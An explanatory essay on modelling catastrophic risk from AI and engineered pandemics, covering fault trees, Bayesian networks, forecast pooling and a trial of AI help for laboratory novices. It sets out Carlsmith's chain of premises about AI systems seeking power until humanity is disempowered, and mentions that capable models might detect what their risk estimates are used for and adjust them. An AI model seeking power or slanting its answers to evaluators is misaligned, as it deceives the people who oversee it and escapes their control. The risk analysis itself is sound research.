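If a disaster requires three events with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, it has a 1% chance. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. This is easy to forget because it feels natural to judge the third event on its own.

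### Methods from nuclear safety

A catastrophic reactor accident is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency directly, but engineers can study the smaller failures that would lead to one. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of such an accident from those failures. The study used event trees and fault trees, which are still the standard diagrams for this work.

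An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces what could happen next. It branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. The conditional trees in the forecasting research have the same branching structure.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with AND or OR. If a reactor loses power only when the grid and the backup generators both fail, an engineer joins those causes with AND and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several failures would be enough, the engineer joins them with OR and subtracts from 1 the chance that none of them happens. Three causes with a 10% chance each give 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

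These calculations are right only if the causes are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the two failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

Experts can often give only a range of probabilities for a stage. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these ranges by picking a random value from each, with likelier values picked more often, and calculating the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle result serves as the central estimate, and the middle 90% of results form a range around it. That range reflects only the uncertainty the modeller entered, so it doesn't account for any stage the modeller left out.

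Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, allow stages to depend on each other. The modeller draws each variable as a point, called a node, and adds an arrow from each variable to any it influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

A made-up example shows how much dependence between steps can matter. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers on average have a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed. But suppose half of the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at every step, while the others have a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 50%, yet about 30% of attacks now succeed, because an attacker who completes one step is probably skilled and will probably complete the rest. In a network, an arrow from skill to each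 step represents this dependence. The modeller can also enter evidence that an attacker has completed the first step, which raises the chance that they are skilled from 50% to 90% and their chance at the second step from 50% to 82%.

### A model of attacks by individuals

The most detailed public example for pandemics is the 2025 model that Luca Righetti built for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and Righetti built the model to estimate how a given test result would bear on the chance of an epidemic. The model covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Attacks by states and attacks with other biological weapons need separate models.

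Righetti uses six kinds of parameter:

- the number of people with each level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom existing defences would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first three give the number of people capable of an attack. Multiplying that number by the share who would try and by the chance of an epidemic gives a yearly probability, and multiplying again by the death toll gives expected deaths. Righetti drew the values from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In the AI scenario, AI helps many more science graduates make a virus and plan an attack, and nobody adds new safeguards. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed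 the work and gave their own figures.

| Result | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, median reviewer | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

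The 90% ranges in brackets are very wide. Without the AI capabilities, the top of Righetti's range is 70 times the bottom and higher than the central estimate with those capabilities. This doesn't make the sevenfold increase doubtful, because the two scenarios share many inputs. If epidemics take off more often than Righetti thinks, for example, both probabilities are too low by the same factor. Like the forecasting surveys, the model is more informative about the size of the change than about the level of risk.

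Each end of the reviewers' ranges is the median of the values they gave for that end. The ranges therefore show how unsure a typical reviewer was, but not how much the reviewers disagreed with each other.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly probability rises less because most of the newcomers have less training, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. Without the AI capabilities, he puts the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology and a tenth of that among science graduates. Ord's argument that doubling the number of capable people roughly doubles the danger assumes that newcomers are as malicious as everyone else. Righetti replaces that assumption with a numerical estimate that critics can dispute. He also assumes that AI doubles the rate of attempts among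 the less specialised groups, presumably because people are more likely to try something that looks achievable.

These rates of attempts are probably the weakest part of the model, because hardly any attempts have occurred. The model multiplies its inputs, so making every rate ten times too high would make the final probability about ten times too high. By contrast, researchers can at least use a laboratory trial to test the ability to make a virus.

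(The published figures don't quite multiply out. The central death toll for an epidemic is 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750, not 2,000. The likely reason is that some of the ranges are lopsided, so the choice of average changes the answer.)

### Chains of argument about AI

No AI system has ever tried to take over the world, so a model of that risk can't start from past attempts. In 2021 Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for worrying into six premises. By 2070:

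1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of how power works.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
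4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the ones before it were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the probability of each premise would be enough to produce that increase. Six equally likely premises give a total of 5% if each has a probability of 61%, and 10% if each has 68%, and few people could say with confidence which of those two probabilities is right for even one premise.

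The total also covers only one kind of disaster. It excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, for example, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole.

Critics argue that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike writing down 98% for anything uncertain, so they give each step 80% or so, and ten steps at 80% multiply to only 11%. They also tend to forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have already happened. For example, if AI systems have done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, many safeguards must have failed, so someone estimating the fifth premise should be much more pessimistic about the remaining safeguards than they are today.

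The reply is that extra steps don't distort the estimate if the modeller gets the conditional probabilities right. A step with a 50% chance can be split into two steps with a chance of about 71% each, and the product stays the same. The objection is therefore about how people choose the numbers, and they can check for the problem by also estimating the total directly, or with fewer steps, and comparing the answers. Carlsmith lists the use of a multi-step argument among his cautions, adds an appendix to guard against some of the problems, and says he mainly hopes to make the debate more productive, not to push a specific number.

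Sceptics in the debates between forecasters made almost the opposite objection. They distrusted arguments with several steps because any step could be wrong. That is a good reason for a low estimate only if every step is necessary, so that the catastrophe could not happen another way.

James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, used the stepwise method to argue for much lower risks than Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. For human extinction from an engineered pandemic, Fodor multiplied the probabilities of five steps: a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible (1%), making it becomes feasible within a century (10%), someone makes and releases it (20%), public health measures fail in every major country (10%), and medical countermeasures come too late (10%). The result is 2 in a million, less than 1/10,000 of Ord's estimate. For AI, Fodor gave a 50% chance that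 it comes to outperform people at essentially everything, then 10% each for its gaining the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to do so, and causing extinction or lasting harm to humanity's prospects. The result is 0.05%, or 1/200 of Ord's estimate.

Fodor warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously but defended the method as more transparent than Ord's. That is fair, because Ord didn't show how he reached his figures. But for most of his inputs, Fodor simply judged a step "unlikely" and assigned it 10%. If every step in the pandemic chain were twice as likely, the total would be 32 times higher. His probabilities for the last two steps also look too low, given that they assume the earlier steps have already happened. A pathogen that could kill everyone would by definition be unusually hard to stop, and whatever made the public health response fail might well make the medical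 response fail too.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave different probabilities for the same steps in the AI chain: 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, or about 1.2% in total. He gave the second step only 5% because he expected many AI systems to exist side by side, with no single one able to dominate. He then redrew the chain so that it also covered many systems seeking power together. This merged the two middle steps into one, which he put at 10%, raising the total to 8%. Shah's beliefs had not changed, but redrawing the steps made his second estimate nearly seven times the first.

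Michael Aird's reply concerned Fodor's comparison of an estimate for extinction from a pandemic with Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, which also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation. Fodor had some evidence that such a collapse is unlikely, since neither the Black Death in Europe nor population losses of up to 90% in 16th-century Mesoamerica ended civilisation there. But even an unlikely collapse could matter, because Fodor's chain gave only a 2 in a million chance of extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent collapse would be 500 times that.

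### From test scores to damage

Righetti modelled one kind of attacker and two levels of AI capability. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wanted a method that could turn any new AI system's test scores into an estimate of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it using cyberattacks, where modellers can start from incident records.

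The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. There are 560 possible combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, represent past attacks, or seem likely to be affected by AI. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

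Next, the modellers use past rates and incident reports to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers make little or no use of AI. An expert then reviews the figures. To test this review, the modellers once falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasoning behind those three. The reviewer objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the test involved only one person.

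To add AI to the model, the modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, as indicators of what a system can do. Trials with human participants would be more informative, but they are expensive and apply only to the AI system that the participants used. Experts then link each benchmark to the model's parameters, using a version of the Delphi method. For example, they might consider an AI system that can reliably do one coding task but nothing harder, and estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to it could develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark score to probability. Completing one risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

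Finally, the modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so it reflects one person's view of the whole attack rather than a mix of views that no expert holds. The simulation produces estimates such as the probability that AI-assisted attacks cause more than $1 billion of damage in a year.

The curve that converts test scores into probabilities is the hardest part to trust. A benchmark shows whether an AI system can do a task under controlled conditions, whereas a real attacker faces defenders who respond. The experts also have to guess what else a system could do if it passed the hardest task, which was also the problem with the virology test.

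Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also put their questions to an AI model playing five different cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between questions based on two benchmarks that test similar skills. This shows that the estimates were consistent, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. The model's estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts, so the two human groups differed from each other.

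Jackson and colleagues report that AI increases the risk across the types of attack in SaferAI's cyberattack models, but for different reasons. Sometimes it makes a step more likely to succeed, and sometimes it lets attackers make more attempts or enables less skilled people to attack. This breakdown is more useful to a defender than a total risk estimate, because stricter limits on repeated attempts would help against a large number of attacks but not against a single better one.

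*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same structure to biological attacks and concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical limit. Righetti's published estimates for such attacks are compatible with that conclusion. A range whose top is 70 times its bottom can still help people compare scenarios, but it is a poor basis for a limit that companies have to obey.

Such limits, or risk thresholds, are normal in other industries. Murray and colleagues point out that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have mostly set thresholds for what a system can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to an attacker with little skill, without saying how much extra harm would follow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes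 using Bayesian networks to estimate that harm. Its example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people. A network for phishing might include how convincing AI-written messages are and how well defences stop them.

A network's main advantage is that it can combine expert opinion with data as the data arrives. The modeller treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks of some type succeed, and the modeller gives that opinion the weight of 20 attacks, six of them successful. If records later show eight successes in 80 real attacks, the combined estimate is 14 successes in 100 attacks, or 14%. The expert's opinion counts for less as evidence accumulates. For catastrophes there may never be enough evidence to outweigh it, so the initial weight the modeller chooses could matter indefinitely.

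The Berkeley group prefers networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. This isn't a strong argument, since both Righetti and SaferAI ran simulations on ranges that came largely from judgement. SaferAI also uses a simple Bayesian network to connect the steps of an attack. The main difference is that SaferAI follows particular attacks in detail, whereas the Berkeley proposal maps the wider system, including defences. The Berkeley proposal is also at an earlier stage and doesn't offer a specific threshold. Its proponents accept that a network could at best estimate the risk, and that society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

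### What the models leave out

Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because people designed every part of it, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system. SaferAI's modellers admit that they favour scenarios resembling past attacks, arguing that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This reasoning seems sound for cybercrime next year, but much less so for catastrophes by 2100.

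Statisticians can partly correct for routes a model omits by adding a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm happens by one of those routes. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A model without a leak term gives a lower bound on the risk in its domain, if its other numbers are right. A lower bound is enough for finding the weakest step in an attack, but it can't show that an AI system is safe, for which a regulator would want an upper bound.

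Adding detail to a model can make its omissions worse. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know, including methods they couldn't list. If the modeller splits that step into named methods, the estimates become easier to make, but the total leaves out any method that isn't on the list. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the pieces, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

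The steps in a model of AI risk are usually not independent. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so one ability is evidence of the other. The number of possible links grows quickly, because a model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes ten pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Experts who already need a month for one model can't estimate 45 more relationships, so most modellers assume that there are none. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also finds that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies.

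Assuming independence can make an estimate too low or too high, depending on the model. When an attack needs several steps and the same skill helps with all of them, the assumption makes success look too unlikely, as in the example of the skilled and unskilled attackers. When several routes lead to the same harm, it makes the harm look too likely. Three routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of harm if they are independent, but only 10% if they all depend on the same breakthrough and succeed or fail together. A large model contains both structures, so its builders may not know whether the total is too high or too low.

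Some parts of a model depend on others. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, for example, more people will probably attempt them. Righetti allows for this by raising the rate of attempts, but SaferAI's simulation doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success. Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, because their experts give a range for the average outcome and not for the worst ones. They would model these extreme events, which include catastrophes, separately.

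Feedback is even harder to include. When attacks increase, defenders improve, and attackers then change their methods. A frightening incident may lead governments to restrict AI, which lowers the chance of a worse one. A standard Bayesian network can't represent these loops because its arrows can't lead back to where they started, so it leaves out part of how threats and responses affect each other.

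Modellers can get around the rule against loops by making a copy of the network for each period, so that this year's attacks influence next year's defences. But ten variables over five years become 50, and the tables of probabilities grow too. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 entries. Modellers can also simulate individual attackers and defenders who react to each other, but then they have to make assumptions about how each one behaves.

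### What modellers haven't settled

In 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these problems. They disagreed about how detailed a model should be. Some doubted that extra detail is useful when the data is so poor, since it can make a guess look like a measurement. There is also no consensus on which type of diagram suits which risk, and results from groups that model the same danger differently may be hard to compare.

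Another open question is who should make the estimates. Few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Superforecasters are good with probabilities but may not know how much a given AI ability would help with one step of an attack. Asking AI models about the dangers of AI is circular, and the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues raises the possibility that more capable models will detect what their answers are for and adjust them. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if the AI's estimates are just as good.

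Nobody can check a whole model against catastrophes that haven't happened, and as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will also get harder to observe what attackers could do without it. The participants suggested testing models in pieces. For example, the laboratory trial with novices bears directly on one of Righetti's parameters, the share of people who could make a virus. A modeller can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. An error in an input that hardly affects the result does little harm, but if the result varies widely across an input's plausible values, readers should ignore the central estimate.

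Models also go out of date. Participants generally thought that modellers should revise them after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates. That requires someone to record the assumption behind every number and watch for evidence against it. Some participants wanted AI developers to build the basic models and outsiders to challenge those models. The paper warns that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it also sells services to.

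There was more agreement that the field needs several models of the same risk. If models with different structures give similar answers, those answers are less likely to result from one group's choice of stages. When the answers differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions cause the difference. Even if two models' estimates of the expected damage differ tenfold, both might rank the same safeguard first. Someone deciding which safeguard to pay for may then not need to know which estimate is right.

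## Combining estimates into an overall figure

Comparing one danger with another usually requires an overall probability, though ranking safeguards may not. Calculating that probability can involve pooling several people's estimates of one risk into a single number, then combining the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and other causes into a total.

### Three ways to pool estimates

The mean of *n* probabilities is their sum divided by *n*:

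(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number.

The third method, the geometric mean of odds, takes a little more work. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% probability means odds of 0.25. To pool *n* people's odds, multiply them together and take the *n*th root:

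*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The pooled probability is then *o*/(1 + *o*). Statisticians also call this method logarithmic pooling because it is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

Suppose one person puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1. The square root of the product of these odds is about 0.1, which converts to a probability of 9.1%, whereas the mean of the two probabilities is 25.5%. The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

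| Rule | 1% and 50% | 0.01% and 50% | 1%, 1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.5% | 25.0% | 17.3% |
| Median | 25.5% | 25.0% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 1.0% | 4.5% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes when the lower estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%, even though someone who says 0.01% is far more confident that the disaster won't happen. The geometric mean falls by a factor of nine. This sensitivity is an advantage if the low estimate reflects real knowledge, but it also gives one overconfident person a lot of influence. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, so researchers who use it have to alter any zeros first.

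The median does not depend on how extreme the outliers are. In the last column, it would still be 1% if the highest answer were 99%. This keeps careless answers from distorting a survey's result, but it also hides a warning from a well-informed minority. LEAP and the dashboard of AI models' forecasts both report medians.

### What the forecasters know

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each of several rules gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if the estimates describe different possible situations, only one of which is real. If AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the risk is 1% in the first case and 50% in the second, the overall risk is 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds is correct in some less familiar cases, such as when two people start from even odds, find separate evidence, and each report log-odds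 twice as large as their evidence justifies.

Neither rule is right for people who have separate evidence and interpret it correctly. Suppose two experts both start out thinking a risk is 1%, and each then learns something different that raises their estimate to 5%. The mean, median and geometric mean are all 5%, but a person who knew both facts should be more worried than either expert. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, apart from their connection with the risk itself, the formula is:

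combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − *π*)/*π*

Here *π* is the probability both experts started from. If that was 1%, the combined estimate is about 22%. If the experts had read the same paper, 5% would be right, because there would be only one piece of evidence. If both had started at 50% and found separate reasons for reassurance, the combined estimate would be about 0.3%. A reader who sees only two estimates of 5% can't tell which case applies, which is a good reason for panels to publish their members' reasoning.

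Forecasting researchers sometimes allow for separate evidence by "extremising", or moving the pooled estimate further from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. For a rare catastrophe, however, extremising always makes a low estimate lower. That would be a mistake in the first example, where the separate evidence pointed to a higher risk.

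On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median, which was slightly more accurate than the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the rule for combining them. The forecasts ranged from 1% to 99%, so the test didn't measure which rule is best for a risk of 0.1%.

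*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean. In its example, someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one of them is simply right, the mean is correct, and it gives 5.5%. Supporters of the mean also argue that the geometric mean may have done well in tests because it gives more extreme answers, which would help if the forecasters were too cautious, whether or not the rule itself was sound.

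Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two estimates, the mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. But decisions about catastrophes usually depend on much lower thresholds. A government that acts on any risk above 10% would act on the mean of 1% and 50%, but not on the geometric mean of their odds.

### Why multiplied estimates are lopsided

The same choice of average caused a dispute over a well-known attempt to lower estimates of AI risk. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates (2022) surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic. They gave probabilities for steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. The essay's headline estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming people develop AI with human-level general abilities. Multiplying the respondents' typical answers for each step gave 18.7%.

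The lower figure came from a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. After 5,000 runs, about half of the results were below 3% and about 5% were 50% or higher. Ord and two colleagues had used the same method in 2018 to argue that people shouldn't be surprised to find no sign of alien civilisations.

The results are lopsided because high and low answers don't cancel out when they are multiplied. One answer of 1% caps the total at 1%, since none of the other probabilities can exceed 100%. Suppose a disaster needs four steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The average for each step is 50%, so the mean risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the median is only 0.8%, the result when two steps have a 90% chance and two have a 10% chance. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the one combination in 16 where all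 four steps have a 90% chance.

Bates was right that a typical result can be far below the mean, but this doesn't show that the lower number is the probability of catastrophe. The 1.6% figure was the geometric mean of odds across the simulated results, and their ordinary mean was 9.65%.

Commenters objected that if the results show how likely different levels of risk are, the overall probability has to be the mean of those levels. One gave an example with two coins, in which you win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both are equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and since you don't know which, your overall chance is the mean, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and anyone who relied on that figure would turn down favorable bets.

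Another commenter found that the essay's own results ruled out 1.6% as the overall probability. The results included a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, and those cases alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability.

A separate objection was that the simulation combined answers from different people. Someone who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about others, which is again the problem of dependence between steps. One commenter imagined a person who gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a simulation picks each step's answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most runs include at least two of the optimist's answers.

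In reply to a commenter, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together, which gave higher figures:

| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same survey can therefore produce an overall estimate of 1.6% or 17.3%. The lower figure also depended heavily on the most extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

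Bates accepted that assuming the answers were independent was the essay's biggest limitation, but argued that any single average would hide the most useful information. Bates gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the neighbourhood once had a bad electrician, the real risk may be 50% in the houses he wired and 1% in the rest. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it. This is a good argument for research into whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. Until the owner knows who did the wiring, though, a fair price for insurance still depends on the mean risk.

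### Adding up different risks

Pooling estimates separately for each risk can also distort the total. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of a pandemic catastrophe and a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe, and another gives 9% and 1%. Assume that at most one of the two can happen, so both experts put the total at 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1% for each risk and about 6.1% in total, while the arithmetic mean gives 5% for each and 10% in total.

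The mean has a different flaw, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). Updating each expert's estimate on new evidence and then averaging can give a different answer from averaging first and then updating. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem, but no formula avoids both flaws. Some statisticians accept this because a group's pooled estimate needn't behave like one person's belief.

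Once there is a single probability for each risk, the simplest way to get the total is to assume that the risks are independent. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one disaster happens is:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the risks of catastrophe from AI (*p*) and engineered pandemics (*q*) are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is *p* + *q* − *pq*. For example, hypothetical risks of 10% from AI and 5% from engineered pandemics give a total of 14.5%. If nobody knows how the two are related, the total could be anywhere from 10%, where every pandemic catastrophe is also an AI catastrophe, to 15%, where the two never happen together. The total for independent risks is close to that maximum. If AI and pandemic catastrophes tend to happen together, the true total is lower than the formula gives.

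Catastrophes from AI and engineered pandemics probably tend to occur together, partly because the categories overlap. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 10 have an AI catastrophe and 5 have an engineered pandemic catastrophe, but in 3 of those 5 an AI system helped make the pathogen. If a forecaster counts these 3 under both headings, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10 + 5 − 3, or 12%.

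A shared cause has a similar effect. Tammet and colleagues give a formula for logical proofs that depend on the same uncertain premise, which also applies to disasters. Suppose both disasters require the same breakthrough in AI, which has probability *s*, and are otherwise unrelated. The chance that both happen is then *pq*/*s*. If *s* is 20%, the chance of both is 2.5%, compared with 0.5% if they were independent, and the chance of at least one falls from 14.5% to 12.5%. Three or more risks can't be combined just by pooling two at a time, because pooling the first two loses the information about which causes they share with the third.

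One kind of disaster can also weaken defences against the other. A severe pandemic could leave governments too stretched to oversee AI companies, and an AI system that damaged hospitals or communications would make an outbreak harder to contain. If the first disaster counts as a catastrophe, a second makes things worse but doesn't change the probability of at least one catastrophe. The link raises that probability when the first disaster is too small to count. For example, an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity could weaken oversight and lead to an AI disaster that kills 10%. Someone who estimates AI risk by assuming an otherwise normal world would leave out this possibility.

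### How much of the total comes from AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people for the total risk directly. LEAP did this for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If AI progress is rapid, its median forecasts were 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. Forecasters who counted AI-assisted pandemics in their AI estimate didn't have to subtract them to estimate the total.

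The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each respondent's AI estimate by the same person's total. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Dividing the two medians for rapid progress, 10% by 15%, gives 67% as well, but the two calculations needn't agree. Imagine a panel of three people:

| Person | Risk from AI | Risk from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
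| First | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Second | 10% | 11% | 91% |
| Third | 19% | 20% | 95% |

The medians are again 10% and 15%, yet the median share is 91%. The middle answer to each question can come from a different person, so dividing one median by the other may give a figure that matches nobody's view. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to divide the 2% median for AI under slow progress by 30% and call the result the panel's estimate of total risk.

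The 67% also depends on what respondents counted as an AI catastrophe. The Institute's summary describes such a catastrophe as "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another. An epidemic started with a chatbot's help fits the first description better than the second, so the 67% may include some pandemic risk. The remaining third doesn't measure pandemic risk alone, since it also includes nuclear war and all other non-AI causes.

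Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 6 for all causes give AI a similar share, 60%. The totals are also close, at 17% for Ord and 15% for LEAP, but largely by coincidence. LEAP's figure assumes rapid AI progress, and the median expert's overall estimate of the risk by 2100 was 10%. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity wouldn't cause. He is therefore much more pessimistic than the panel.

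Combining only Ord's figures for AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30), and treating them as independent, gives 13%. Doubling the pandemic risk would raise this to 16%, and doubling the AI risk would raise it to nearly 23%. A total like Ord's mostly reflects its author's estimate of AI risk, and even a large change in pandemic risk could be hard to see in it.

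## Why net effects are hard to attribute

An overall probability doesn't show how much each development contributed to it, and sometimes a development's contribution has no single value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes five times as many people capable of an attack and that screening DNA orders stops four attacks in five. If the risk with neither is 1 unit, it is 5 with AI alone, 0.2 with screening alone and 1 with both. AI therefore adds 4 units of risk without screening but only 0.8 with it, so its contribution depends on what else is in place. The real list of factors is much longer, and Jackson and colleagues argue that current risk models can't handle so many interacting variables.

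An experiment avoids this problem by changing one factor and holding the rest constant. Researchers can't run one on a catastrophe, but they can on some of the steps that lead to one. The best example is a 2025 laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of work an attacker would have to do.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The staff who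 judged their work didn't know which group anyone was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, but with only nine successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Their data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

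The secondary results suggest that AI was some help. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. On one core task, 80% of the AI users who attended nearly every session succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a significant difference. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less trustworthy than a planned one. Still, it is more accurate to say that AI gave these novices at most a modest advantage than to say that it made no difference.

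This effect is surprisingly small for models that outperform experts on written tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work. People who used AI more did no better on the one task with enough data to check.

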